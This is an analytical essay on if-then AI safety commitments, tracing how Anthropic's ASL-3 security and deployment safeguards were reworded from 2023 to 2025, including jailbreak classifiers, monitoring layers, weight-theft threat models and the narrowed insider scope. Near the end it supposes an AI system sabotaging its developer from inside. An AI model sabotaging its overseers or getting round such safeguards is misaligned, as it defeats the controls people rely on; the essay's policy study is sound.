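# Specifying AI safeguards in advance and amending them as capability thresholds approach

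## What the safeguard half of an if-then commitment contains

An if-then commitment is a promise to have specified safeguards in place if an AI model reaches a specified level of dangerous capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model can walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must ensure that ordinary users cannot easily get that help from it. A developer that cannot do this in time delays the release, or stops developing the model, until it can.

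People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still accept the same if-then commitment. Those who expect a model to reach the capability threshold next year expect the safeguards next year, and those who expect no model ever to reach it give up little beyond the cost of running tests. The difficulty is that the developer has to describe safeguards for a system that nobody has built.

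In September 2023, ARC Evals (the nonprofit METR since that December), a group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, set out the general scheme in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It wanted every such policy to have five parts, including protective measures and accountability. Under accountability, it asked that changes to the policy itself not happen "in a rushed or opaque way". The AI developer Anthropic had published its own Responsible Scaling Policy a week earlier, thanking ARC Evals for advice. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), agreeing to explain how they would choose their safeguards, including security controls for unreleased model weights. According to the UK government, they also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below their thresholds. Each company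 could decide how to word its safeguards. The name came last. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others recommended "if-then commitments" in a 2024 paper in *Science*, as *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* recounts, and Karnofsky adopted the term in September 2024.

### The trigger and the response

The "if" half of the commitment is a capability threshold, the level of dangerous capability that triggers the safeguards. The "then" half is the required safeguards, the protections the developer says must be in place once a model reaches that level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) uses the threshold to determine when the company must strengthen its protections and the required safeguards to determine what standard then applies.

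In Karnofsky's fuller version of the weapons example, the trigger is more precise than the safeguards. The trigger describes a would-be attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. It is met when the model's advice gives that person a chance of success of, for instance, more than 10 percent. The safeguards require that a determined actor "reliably fail" to get the advice and that it be "highly unlikely" that a terrorist could obtain the model, but Karnofsky attaches no figure to either phrase.

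The safeguard half consists of two standards, one for each of those requirements. A deployment standard limits misuse of a model by its users, and Anthropic counts its own employees as users along with its customers. A developer can meet this standard by training the model to refuse harmful requests, running a second AI system to detect them, or trying to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. A security standard protects the model's weights from theft. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) describes three developers' frameworks, all of which pair their capability thresholds with both kinds of protection.

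A capability threshold need not require both a security standard and a deployment standard. Anthropic's 2025 policy requires both at ASL-3 (the third of its numbered AI Safety Levels) for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For a model that could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, it requires the ASL-3 security standard and a written case about the risks of misaligned goals, but not the ASL-3 deployment standard.

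### Model weights, and what a thief gets

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Setting them through training is expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model, by the report's estimate, costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief who copies the weights therefore avoids nearly all of the cost, and needs only some computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal.

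The thief also escapes the deployment safeguards. Some of these, such as the monitoring system that reads each request, the logs, and the power to close an account, depend on the developer's servers and are not copied with the weights. Refusal training is copied, because it is part of the weights, but a person who holds the weights can train it away. Karnofsky cites experiments in which researchers did this cheaply to Meta's Llama 2, and Anthropic (2023) judged in the first version of its policy that anyone could almost certainly do it for less than 1 percent of what the model cost to train. Removing the dangerous knowledge might protect against theft, since a thief cannot unlock knowledge the model lacks, but Karnofsky describes the methods for it as unproven or very costly, and a model that really lacked the knowledge would not have crossed the threshold.

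The security standard has to be in place earlier than the deployment standard. A developer with poor misuse protections can keep the model switched off, but one with poor security is exposed to theft as soon as the weights exist, even if nobody uses them. In 2023, METR advised developers in that position to secure the weights as well as possible and develop no more models of that kind until their security was good enough. A theft also cannot be undone. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

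Developers concentrate on protecting the weights partly because other assets are harder to protect. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, and most work with them does not require anyone to read or copy them freely. An architecture, by contrast, is small enough for an engineer to memorise and take elsewhere. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the organisation's approach to such know-how, some of which a person can pass on in a brief conversation.

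### RAND's five security levels

A commitment to be "secure against theft" means little unless it specifies which attackers the security should stop. RAND's 2024 report provides a scale that ranks security by the strongest attacker a system can probably stop, and several developers have since drawn on it.

- SL1 stops amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers and people who attack at random.
- SL2 stops professional hackers who are looking for an easy target and make only a moderate effort.
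- SL3 stops criminal hacking syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4 stops the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, of which the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 a year.
- SL5 stops most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

RAND built the scale from the literature and interviews with about thirty experts. Its researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribery and armed break-in, and scored how feasible each was for each class of attacker. They then assigned protective measures against each attack to the lowest level whose class of attacker could plausibly carry it out. Each level therefore has a definition, which names a class of attacker, and a benchmark, which lists the minimum measures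 the experts thought a system would need.

The experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about details at SL3 and about fundamentals above it. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND considered SL5 unattainable in 2024. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first set of requirements for that level, appeared in May 2026.

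RAND's scale does not include insiders in the threat model until SL3, although RAND warns that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. At SL3, RAND groups them with outside criminals because defending against either takes a similar investment, but the measures only partly overlap. A developer could therefore do much of the SL3 work against outsiders and still be vulnerable to its own staff.

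### Three ways to write the same safeguard

A developer that wants to promise that nobody will steal its model's weights can write the promise as a measure it will take, an outcome it will achieve, or an argument it will have to make. Each form lets an outsider check different things.

"Two people must approve access to the weights" is a measure. RAND lists approval by more than one person in its SL3 benchmark, and an appendix to Anthropic's 2023 policy has similar items, including "multi-party controls" against insiders and access through managed interfaces instead of direct downloads. If the developer lets an auditor in, the auditor can test such a rule by requesting the weights with only one approval and seeing whether the request fails. People without access have to rely on the developer's statement, but it is a plain factual claim that an employee could contradict. If the developer drops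 the rule, readers can see the deletion by comparing the two versions of the policy.

The auditor cannot conclude that the weights are safe. RAND points out that a thief can get around an otherwise thorough defence by stealing a less protected copy. A two-person rule on the research cluster, for example, does not protect a copy that a business partner runs on its own premises. RAND's experts also agreed more readily on which measures belonged in a benchmark than on which mattered most, so even a complete checklist does not show how much risk remains. Lists also become outdated, and RAND expected its own to need correction over time.

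An outcome is a promise about the result. In 2023, for example, Anthropic committed to harden its security so that non-state attackers "are unlikely to be able to steal model weights". Such a promise is useful in a fast-moving field because the developer can change its methods as attacks change without rewording the promise. An outsider can tell which attackers the promise covers (its attacker scope) if the developer has spelled it out. The phrase "non-state attackers" alone doesn't make clear whether an employee acting on their own behalf is included.

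Establishing whether theft is in fact unlikely is much harder. The absence of any known theft is weak evidence, since RAND reports that most intrusions by the more advanced groups go undiscovered for years. A hired team that tries to break in and fails gives better evidence, but mostly about attackers with similar skill and budget. RAND calls judging which real systems meet a given level "challenging and even controversial". The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers had not publicly stated their levels, and guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3.

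"Unlikely" is also ambiguous. A developer that writes only that word has not said whether it means that a single attempt at theft is unlikely to succeed or that theft is unlikely over many attempts. RAND's feasibility scores refer to a single operation, and RAND warns that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. With a hypothetical 5 percent chance of success per attempt, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

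In the remaining form, the developer promises to justify itself, for example by making "a strong case that theft will not raise the risk" before it trains or releases a model. Anthropic's policies contain a precedent, called an "affirmative case", though it concerns a model's own misbehaviour rather than theft. In 2023 the company suggested that a future level might require an affirmative case that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures. By 2025 it had said that such a case would contain evidence on the model's capabilities and alignment, the mitigations, and the overall reasoning.

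If the developer publishes its case, outsiders can check it for missing evidence and bad inferences. A promise about outcomes gives them less to check. But the developer decides whether its own case is strong unless the policy names another judge. A promise to make a strong case also leaves open what the argument may rest on. The developer could argue that its security is good, or that a thief would gain little from stealing the model because defences against biological attack have improved or rival models can already do the same things. The second argument could meet the standard even if the developer's security were poor.

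Anthropic recognised a version of this problem in 2023. It allowed that better defences in the world might one day justify moving a model down a safety level, but it refused to count the existence of other companies' dangerous language models as a reason, because it feared a "race to the bottom". A developer can narrow an argument standard by ruling out some premises in advance, as Anthropic did here. Without such limits, the developer may never need to amend the text, because a new argument can satisfy the existing wording.

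Policies often mix the forms. Anthropic's first version had an outcome in the main text, measures in the appendix and an argument in its sketch of the next level. Mixing them raises the question of which wording binds if a developer has installed every listed measure but still thinks theft likely, or has skipped one but is confident that its weights are safe. For its own scale, RAND gives priority to the outcome. It offers the benchmarks as guidance for security teams, not as a compliance regime, and accepts that an organisation may reach the same level by somewhat different means. This is sensible engineering advice, but it leaves outsiders without a list of measures to hold the developer to.

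## How Anthropic rewrote its ASL-3 standard between 2023 and 2024

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, Anthropic described its ASL-3 safeguards largely as measures it would take. In version 2.0, published in October 2024, it described them largely as results it would achieve and arguments it would make. All of its models were still at ASL-2, the level below, so Anthropic rewrote the standard before having to meet it. It first released a model under ASL-3, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). By July 2026, the RSP had reached version 3.4.

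### The 2023 text

In Version 1.0, Anthropic promised to have "containment measures" ready before it trained a model with ASL-3 capabilities, and deployment measures ready before anyone inside or outside the company used that model.

Containment mostly meant security. Anthropic had to make non-state attackers unlikely to steal the weights and prevent states from stealing them "without significant expense". A footnote defined non-state attackers to include hacker groups, terrorist groups and industrial spies, and to exclude about ten groups with state-level resources. Anthropic also promised to limit knowledge of its training techniques to employees who needed it. In an appendix, it committed to a list of security "themes", including central storage of the weights, an inventory of all software, a cap on queries per set of credentials, sweeps of the premises for intruders, and honeypots (decoys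 that expose attackers who access them). It described the list as a preview of the forthcoming RAND report and promised a fuller list after the report was published.

The deployment side had seven measures. The most demanding was red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. World-class experts had to attack the complete system, including its refusal training and misuse detection, without getting information that would significantly enable a catastrophe. Anthropic expected this to take at least many dozens of hours per topic. It would repeat the exercise for every way of offering the model, including any service that let customers retrain it. For both customers and its own staff, it would run automated misuse detection and keep inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. It would promptly fix any jailbreak, meaning a way of getting past the model's safeguards. Its example of a prompt fix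 was one made within half the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur. It also promised to tell other AI developers about vulnerabilities and incidents, and to reserve some dangerous capabilities for vetted users such as cancer researchers.

Of these figures, only the 30 days was a fixed minimum. The dozens of hours were an expectation, and Anthropic said it would refine the method. The time allowed for patching was half the time a terrorist would need to act on what a jailbreak gave him. If he needed eight weeks, Anthropic would have four to fix it. But nobody knows how long he would need, and Anthropic would have no way of measuring it.

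### What changed

In the table, "looser" means that Anthropic removed or lowered a minimum, and "vaguer" means that it kept a requirement's aim but removed the detail.

| Subject | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by a state that targets Anthropic | Impossible "without significant expense" | Out of scope | Looser |
| Theft by others | Unlikely for hackers, terrorists and industrial spies | "Highly protected" against these, most employees and untargeted state campaigns | Stricter |
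| Security controls | A list of themes, such as central storage of weights | Four criteria, with the kinds of control Anthropic expects to use | Vaguer |
| Training techniques | Need-to-know access | No requirement | Looser |
| Logs | At least 30 days | "Any necessary" retention | Looser |
| Red-teaming effort | Many dozens of expert hours per topic expected | Hours, access and pass mark left open | Vaguer |
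| Red-teaming result | No help that "significantly enables" catastrophic misuse | Help that "greatly increases" ability to cause harm is "highly unlikely" | Slightly looser |
| Patching | Promptly, for example in half the time harm would take | Promptly enough to prevent a meaningful rise in risk | Vaguer |
| Incident disclosure to other developers | Promised | No requirement | Looser |
| Models on partners' systems | Contracts bind partners to the same or similar measures | Anthropic documents how the model meets the criteria there | Mixed |
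| Proof that the safeguards suffice | No set document | Safeguards report, with yearly re-approval | Stricter |
| Security staff | "Substantial capacity" | Roughly 5–10% of employees expected | More precise |

Anthropic listed the new attacker scope as a clarification in its changelog. That is a fair description for criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not for states. The explicit mention of employees is an improvement, although a footnote exempted one kind of insider. If a state had singled out Anthropic and stolen the weights cheaply, the company would have missed its own standard under version 1.0 but could still have complied fully with version 2.0, because the only state operations left in scope were broad, untargeted campaigns.

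Anthropic excluded the targeted operations because, it argued, further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase such attackers' ability to do harm. This is plausible, since a state with its own weapons scientists gains less from a stolen model than a novice does. But the tests were to use ASL-4 thresholds that the company had not yet written. Even so, the exclusion may have reduced protection only modestly in practice, because nobody had put a figure on "significant expense" and controls that stop a well-funded criminal gang also make theft more expensive for a state.

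The red-teaming criterion changed less, in ways that are easy to miss. Version 2.0 replaces "significantly" with "greatly", so a system must enable more harm before it fails. It also compares the model's help with "other available tools" and no longer excludes rivals' language models, as the 2023 version did, so a competitor's model could count as one of those tools.

"Any necessary" log retention could mean keeping logs for more than 30 days. The wording is still looser than a fixed 30-day period because it appears only among examples of what Anthropic might do, so a company that kept no logs could claim to comply if it thought none were necessary.

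In 2023 Anthropic had promised that if a model in training came close to ASL-3 before the containment measures were ready, it would stop training until they were. In 2024, version 2.0 instead let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve interim measures that gave "the same level of assurance", such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. Anthropic would still not train an equally or more capable model until ASL-3 security was in place. Version 2.0 also made the last resort stricter. Anthropic had previously promised to convene its leaders to decide whether to delete a dangerous model's weights, but it now promised to delete them if no interim measure would be enough, though it expected this to happen rarely.

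### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic explained in the changelog that it had made the safeguards "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused" so that it could adapt them as it learned more about risks and protections. It had reached this view by May 2024, when it published a post that appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*. Anthropic wrote in the post that it is often hard in such a fast-moving field to define protections in advance, or even the methods for judging whether they work. It proposed to outline the protections it expected to use and set the standard of proof they would have to meet.

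Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) gave a second argument, that the company had learned from a year's experience to build more flexibility into its policies. That experience is weak support for loosening safeguards, because the four shortfalls from version 1.0 that Anthropic listed on its updates page all concerned capability testing, not safeguards. Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some placeholder tasks without updating the policy, left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and, in one domain, run tests that it had not designed to show the required safety margin.

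The May post contains better evidence. Anthropic had found that ASL-3 security would change every part of its employees' daily work. It had also come to regard the compromise of an insider's device as its greatest risk, so it was concentrating on multi-party approval and time-limited access to the model weights. Having identified that risk, it had good reason not to spread its effort evenly over the 2023 list. But that list already included multi-party controls, and Anthropic had found only that they mattered more than most of the other items.

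### How much of version 2.0 an outsider could check

Monitoring is the easiest of the deployment standard's seven criteria to hold Anthropic to. The company has to state in advance what evidence would show that the system is operating within the accepted risk, and how it will review that evidence. If it specified a maximum number of successful jailbreaks per month, for example, anyone who saw the figure could later tell whether the system had exceeded it. But Anthropic chooses the evidence and can omit sensitive details from what it publishes.

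The criterion on third-party environments also produces a record that can be inspected, since Anthropic must document how the model meets the other criteria when a cloud company runs it for its own customers. For trusted users, who may receive a version with weaker safeguards, Anthropic must write down who qualifies and show that vetting, access controls and monitoring give "equivalent" assurance. An auditor would have to judge whether the assurance is equivalent.

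Defence in depth means using several layers of protection, each meant to catch what the last one missed. An auditor could count the layers and attack them one by one, but could not say whether they catch enough. Anthropic mentioned a high recall rate (the share of harmful requests that a system catches) only as an example and gave no number.

The standard requires a "compelling case" that Anthropic has mapped the ways of misusing the model, red-teaming that shows attackers are "highly unlikely" to succeed, and jailbreaks fixed "promptly enough". Anthropic itself judges whether it has met these criteria. In a footnote it declined to specify the red-teaming hours, the testers' level of access or the pass mark, reasoning that the right pass mark depends on other things, such as how good its monitoring is and how fast it can respond. This is true, because a developer that finds and closes a jailbreak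 within an hour can tolerate more of them than one that takes a month. But without a stated pass mark, nobody outside the company can say in advance what result would count as a failure.

The security standard has four criteria. One of them, threat modelling, requires Anthropic to connect the likely attackers to the assets they want and the routes they might take, for instance with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques.

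The criterion on security frameworks is by far the longest. It covers access controls, the supply chain of software and hardware, monitoring, staffing, and published guidance such as RAND's report, which Anthropic would follow "where appropriate". Most of the specific controls come after the words "we expect". The criterion also contains the standard's only staffing figure, which is 5 to 10 percent of employees doing security and "security-adjacent" work. Headcount is easy to verify, but Anthropic had already reported in its May post that around 8 percent of its employees did such work, so it could meet the figure without hiring anyone. A broad reading of "security-adjacent" would make the figure even easier to meet.

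The audit requirement is oddly worded. Anthropic must "develop plans" to audit its security programme and to share the findings with management, so on a strict reading the plans are enough. Anthropic expected the audits to include independent checks of its threat model, tests of a sample of its controls, and attacks by outside experts with a record in competitions. Such results would be far better evidence than a list of themes, but the text does not require Anthropic to have them before it declares the standard met.

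The fourth criterion applies the same documentation rule to partners' systems. Version 1.0 already covered partners through their contracts, so only the documentation requirement is new.

### The safeguards report

Anthropic brought the criteria together in a new document, the safeguards report, which describes the measures and argues that they meet the standard. The idea came partly from safety cases, the structured arguments that operators in other high-risk industries use to justify running a hazardous system. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the report and decide whether Anthropic has met the standard. Before going ahead, they share the decision, the report and any feedback with the board of directors and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must reapprove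 the safeguards at least once a year. Anthropic also promised to publish a summary of the report when it deploys a model, and to notify the US government if a model needs more than ASL-2 protection.

This improves on version 1.0, which did not require anyone to argue in writing, at a set point, that the safeguards were good enough. It is weaker than what Anthropic sketched in May 2024, when the company proposed making its standards less specific in exchange for stronger proof. Version 2.0 gave up more of the specifics than it gained in proof. Anthropic's example in May was a security standard that named the goal and left the controls open, backed by detailed control lists, review by disinterested experts and approval by the board. Under version 2.0, the board is told of the decision but does not have to approve it. Outside experts contribute during the company's assessment, and Anthropic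 "may" consult them again before the final decision.

### The plan published the same day

The missing detail did not disappear. On the day it released version 2.0, Anthropic also published "non-binding descriptions" of the ASL-3 safeguards it planned.

For deployment, it described four layers. The first is access control, which includes vetting any partner whose work requires weaker safeguards. The second is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that score each request and each answer as the model produces it, so that the system can cut off a dangerous answer partway through. The third is slower monitoring, which examines the text afterwards. One version would have a small model scan everything and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. The fourth is a response to jailbreaks that get through, in which staff retrain the classifiers. If no fix is ready, they adjust the model's instructions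 in the meantime.

The security half lists 17 controls, and many of them bear on insiders:

- Employees hold different clearance levels, with permissions set by role, and work in compartments that limit what any one of them can reach.
- Researchers use tools that do not give them direct access to the weights.
- Nobody keeps standing high-level access to the weights. An employee who needs access must confirm it on a hardware device, give a reason and get another employee's approval, and the access then expires.
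- Security staff review access to the weights by hand as well as with automated alerts.
- Outside testers simulate attacks by insiders, and honeypots include fake model weights.

The rule on access to the weights is more exact than anything in the 2023 appendix. The plan keeps much of that appendix, including the software inventory, the physical sweeps and the compartments around training techniques, but drops the cap on queries per set of credentials. The wording of the remaining items is still firm. However, Anthropic had committed to the themes in 2023, while in 2024 it could abandon any item on the list without amending its policy.

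Anthropic had promised that, after the RAND report came out, it would publish a fuller list of the measures it had implemented. The report came out in May 2024. The list on the October page does not quite fulfill that promise, because it mixes controls already in place with plans and does not mark which are which.

### The critics

The LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* appeared the same day. It described the deployment safeguards as "more meta" than before, closer to a promise to make a safety case later. The post at first treated this as acceptable, because it is hard to work out exact protections, and how to verify them, in advance. But it then argued that such a policy fails the "LeCun test", named after Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who doubts that AI poses a catastrophic threat. The test asks whether the policy would still keep a company safe if its leaders did not take the danger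 seriously. If the text does not constrain the people who apply it, the procedure has to, and the post argued that the procedure amounted to little more than the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer deciding.

In the comments, the author was harsher about security, saying that the new standard had abandoned various specifics and read more like a discussion of security themes than an if-then commitment. Another commenter disagreed, saying that version 2.0 was much more specific about which attackers the company had to stop and how it should validate its defences, and that these parts mattered most. The author came to agree, reasoning that nobody knew which protections would deserve priority, so tying the company to particular ones would waste effort. The author thought it was better for the company to commit to goals, provided that outsiders audited the commitment.

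The commenter is right that the standard became clearer about which attackers it covers, but its scope also became narrower for states. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 with the RSP as his main work, later gave some support to the author's second thoughts. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that the company had made its models harder to jailbreak for the uses of most concern than it would have without something very like the RSP. He attributed much of this to a clearly stated goal, which got many departments with other priorities to cooperate. He is not a neutral source, since he had advised Anthropic on meeting the standard, and he was unsure whether the result had been worth the effort.

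The condition about auditing remained in dispute. An Anthropic employee replied to the post that no third party could at that time perform the kind of audit its author wanted. Someone from METR answered that this conclusion would be misleading. They said that METR had limited capacity, but that developers' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle, and that lighter checks, such as placing an observer inside a company, needed much less of METR's time. Version 2.0 provides for an outside review about once a year, but Anthropic limited it to whether the company had followed its own procedures and expressly excluded whether the safeguards worked.

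## The May 2025 change to which insiders ASL-3 security must stop

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the set of employees whom ASL-3 security had to stop from stealing model weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 and put ASL-3 into effect for the first time. Unlike the 2024 rewrite, this change came when a model was about to need the standard.

The change consists of one footnote and a paragraph of explanation in the changelog. Anthropic called it a "minor revision" in its public log of updates. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected on 23 May, the day after the release. He wrote that Anthropic had quietly lowered the bar at the last minute so it could meet its own requirements, and that the change might affect a large share of the technical staff.

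### The two footnotes

The footnote is attached to "internal employees" in the list of attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), in effect from 31 March, the company promised "robust insider risk controls to mitigate most insider risk", but excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it promised "robust controls to mitigate basic insider risk" and excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

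| | Version 2.1 (31 March 2025) | Version 2.2 (14 May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Mitigate "most" insider risk | Mitigate "basic" insider risk |
| Out of scope | Insiders who are highly sophisticated and compromised by a state | Insiders who are sophisticated, and insiders compromised by a state |
| Meaning of "sophisticated" | Not defined | Has standing access to systems that process weights, or can request temporary access |
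| Further improvements | As part of preparing for ASL-4 | As part of preparing for "higher security levels" |

Under the new footnote, ASL-3 security does not have to stop an insider who is either highly sophisticated or working for a state. The old footnote excluded only insiders who were both.

Anthropic also used "sophisticated" in an unusual sense, to describe an insider's access rather than their skill. A basic insider is someone without "persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights". A sophisticated insider is someone who "has persistent access or can request time-limited access" to those systems. An engineer who knows little about security therefore counts as sophisticated if they can request access.

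The change mainly affects employees with access who act for themselves or for a private party, such as an engineer with a grudge or one bribed by a rival company. It changed less than it seems to for insiders working for states, because the main text of both version 2.1 and version 2.2 excludes any state programme that specifically targets Anthropic, and gives "insider compromise" as an example of how one might do so. Version 2.1 was inconsistent about unsophisticated spies, whom the footnote left in scope and the main text seemed to exclude. Version 2.2 removed that inconsistency.

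Anthropic did not change the main text to match. The list of attackers in scope still includes "internal employees", and the executive summary still describes the test as protection against "non-state attackers". An employee who copies the weights to sell them is a non-state attacker in the ordinary sense, so anyone who skipped the footnote would think the standard covered him. Anthropic was more careful in its report on activating ASL-3, which lists "basic insiders" as in scope and sophisticated insiders as out of scope.

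Greenblatt's word "quietly" is only partly fair. Anthropic published a comparison of the new version with the old one and gave its reasons, and Greenblatt thanked the company for doing so. But it did little to draw attention to the change. The accompanying announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, said Anthropic would keep improving "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats". Only readers who knew the new definition would realise that this meant threats from anyone with access. Journalists mostly focused on other aspects of the release. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) presented the news as a tightening of security, with a filter on the model and limits on outbound traffic. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was more critical, but about a different promise, concerning ASL-4.

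### How many employees the change leaves out

The effect of the new definition depends on how many people can request access. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, none of whom works for a foreign state. Fifty have standing access to systems that process the weights, 350 can request temporary access, and the other 600 have no access and can't request it.

| Group (invented figures) | Employees | In scope, version 2.1 | In scope, version 2.2 |
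|---|---|---|---|
| Standing access | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Can request access | 350 | 350 | 0 |
| Neither | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 |

The number of employees in scope falls from 1,000 to 600. Most of the drop comes from excluding employees who "can request" access. If Anthropic had excluded only those with standing access, 950 would have stayed in scope.

Counting people understates the effect of the change, because the 400 no longer covered are the people best placed to steal the weights. Suppose each of them is ten times as likely to succeed as each of the 600 colleagues without access. The 400 then account for about 87 percent of insider risk (4,000/4,600). On those figures, the old promise to mitigate "most insider risk" would have required controls on at least some of the 400, while the new promise requires controls on none of them.

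The definition also excludes just as many insiders when a company adopts the good security practice of replacing standing access to the weights with temporary access. Anthropic's October 2024 plan to do this was an improvement, because a thief who takes over an account at a random moment usually won't get access to the weights. In the invented company, the plan would move 50 people from the first row of the table to the second, but all 400 would still be out of scope. The excluded group shrinks only if fewer people are allowed to request access.

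Taken literally, the two definitions overlap. An employee who could request access but hasn't is a basic insider because he doesn't have access, and a sophisticated one because he can request it. Anthropic didn't say which label applies, but presumably he counts as sophisticated, because otherwise the words about requesting access would have no effect.

It also did not explain what counts as a system that processes model weights. Greenblatt guessed that it meant any way of working with the weights except through a trusted, restricted interface that only lets employees query the model. Much of a research company's technical staff might need more access than that. A narrower reading would cover only people the company has authorised to handle the weights themselves.

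Anthropic's own staff have not been sure which reading is right. In late 2025 the question came up again when Oliver Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that the company had failed to protect its weights from the cloud providers that host them. An Anthropic employee whom Habryka calls Holden, evidently Karnofsky, replied that the May update had put this threat out of scope. When pressed on the wording, he said he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights and was "not sure (even after asking around)" why the definition said something else. If Karnofsky could not find out why the definition was worded as it was, outsiders were unlikely to apply it correctly.

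The policy, the update log and the activation report do not say how many people count as sophisticated insiders. Habryka wrote that he and others who had read the policy had thought there were perhaps 50 to 100. He put the number at 2,000 to 3,000 if the term also included people at the cloud companies, as Anthropic's reply implied. These are guesses, and Karnofsky thought that most of the people who met the definition worked at Anthropic. Still, a security standard gives careful readers little basis for judging the risk if they can differ by a factor of 20 or more about how many insiders it does not have to stop.

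### Whether a stolen model adds to the danger from weapons

Anthropic gave a separate reason for the change under each of the two capability thresholds that trigger ASL-3 security. For the first, the weapons threshold CBRN-3, it argued that the danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (one that works reliably whatever the question) than through theft. It added that only a "relatively small number of employees" might be able to steal the weights, too few to affect the risk significantly.

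There are good reasons for this. A universal jailbreak can spread across the internet within hours, and anyone with an account can try it. Stolen weights are harder to use because the thief needs suitable computers and the skill to run the model on them. The thief may also prefer not to share the model. An employee who steals it for a rival company, for example, has no obvious reason to give it to terrorists.

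Karnofsky defended the exclusion along similar lines in his exchange with Habryka. At this level of capability, he worried mainly about individuals and small groups of terrorists. He thought securing the weights against people with authorised access would add only limited benefit, partly because a company has selfish reasons to keep their number small and to vet them.

Greenblatt answered that the thief's motive may not be the same as the final user's. As models become more valuable, more people will want to steal them for ordinary commercial reasons, and a stolen model could then spread widely. The risk would grow as people got better at drawing out the model's capabilities. If that is right, the small number of potential thieves is not very reassuring, because any number of people could use weights that a single employee copied.

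The activation report partly supports him. In it, Anthropic said that AI would contribute to these weapons mostly by helping with slow processes that need repeated interactions, and that stolen weights could give an attacker the "persistent and unfettered access" such help requires. A jailbreak gives less access, because Anthropic aimed to strengthen its defences against a newly discovered one within days to weeks, whereas it cannot patch a model running on somebody else's computers. So even if a jailbreak is more likely than a theft, it may do less harm.

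The comparison with jailbreaks is also weak because Anthropic was introducing new classifiers on 22 May to make harmful universal jailbreaks less likely. The more effective they were, the weaker its argument about relative likelihood would become. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of such a jailbreak is 20 percent and the chance of a harmful theft is 5 percent. If the classifiers cut the first figure to 4 percent, theft becomes the more likely of the two, even though its own probability hasn't changed.

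The same argument applies to corporate spies, whom Anthropic kept in scope. They too are few and have little reason to arm terrorists, so if weapons risk comes mainly through jailbreaks, it is not obvious why CBRN-3 should require strong protection against them. Karnofsky went further and said the threat required security that "screens off most opportunistic attackers", which is almost word for word how the policy describes the lower standard, ASL-2. This may be a sound view of the risk, but it is a reason to doubt the ASL-3 security standard as a whole. It does not explain why the standard should cover corporate spies but not the company's own engineers.

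The two sides disagreed little about Claude Opus 4. Greenblatt was "somewhat sympathetic" to the view that security did not matter very much at CBRN-3, and thought there was a defensible case for the weaker standard at that threshold. He did not think a temporary lapse in security for the model was a big deal. He was more worried about the second threshold.

### Whether a stolen model adds to the danger from automated research

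The other threshold, AI R&D-4, concerns automating an entry-level researcher's work. Anthropic argued that the threats at this level generally do not depend on theft, because they consist of an AI system sabotaging the company from inside. Keeping employees away from the weights would not prevent such sabotage.

This is true of sabotage, but sabotage is not the only risk. Greenblatt pointed out that a model able to replace junior researchers would also be fast, cheap and better than people at some narrow tasks, so it could speed up AI research considerably. He guessed that a model just over the threshold might make progress about 1.5 times as fast. A less careful company or a hostile government that stole the model would get the same speedup, possibly without any of the safeguards.

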